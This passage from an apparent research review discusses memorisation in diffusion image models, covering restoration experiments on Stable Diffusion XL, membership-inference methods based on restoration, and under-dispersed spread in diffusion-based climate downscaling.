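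Settling on a stable picture doesn't prove memorisation. In an early CIFAR-10 model, 51% of the cycled images settled on stripes, plain colours or other pictures that matched no single training image. With more training, this share fell to 16% and then to 1%.

Restoration has also revealed likely memorisation in a large model. In *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024) took 10,000 random pictures from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and added heavy noise to their latent codes. Stable Diffusion XL restored many of them almost exactly, without captions. Restoration produced near-identical matches much more often than ordinary generation did. Some of the similarity could come from information left in the noisy codes. The model's developers have not disclosed its training set, so the study had no comparison group of images known to be unseen.

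### Other models and other data

Several methods use restoration to test whether an image was in a model's training set. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, describes one that damages an image, restores it and compares the result with the original, because models restore training images more consistently than unseen ones. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) lists a method that requests slight variations of an image, averages them and checks how close the average is to the original. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) puts an image's content into the starting noise and measures how closely the model's output resembles the image.

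The amount of damage also affects the results of these tests. According to *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025), heavy noise shrinks the difference between training images and unseen ones, while light noise preserves it. This agrees with Kim and Lee's finding that models copy more when given informative conditions.

Climate researchers have seen the loss of variety on unseen inputs, but they did not compare these with training inputs. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) tested two diffusion methods that add detail to coarse weather maps. With both methods, the ratio of spread to actual error was 0.23 for one wind component, when it should be close to 1. In *Multi-model ocean oxygen fields predicted by conditional diffusion models* (2026), researchers had to widen the spread by a median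 factor of about 12 for climate models outside the training set.

Malign generalisation could be responsible, but so could differences between the training data and the new inputs. One of the two weather methods, diffusion posterior sampling, normally steers a model trained without conditions, so Kim and Lee's mechanism would not explain its narrow spread.

Nobody has yet established how far the CelebA results apply to large restoration models. The results come from one dataset of small greyscale faces, and the networks received the condition as an extra image channel, whereas large models often receive it through other kinds of layers. Kim and Lee also drew the noise in each noisy condition once and kept it fixed, so the same noise always identified the same face. A system that adds new noise at each training step would have a less reliable cue to the image's identity, and might copy less.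 Kim and Lee's theory also leaves out duplicated images, which occur in large collections and have been linked to copying by other researchers.
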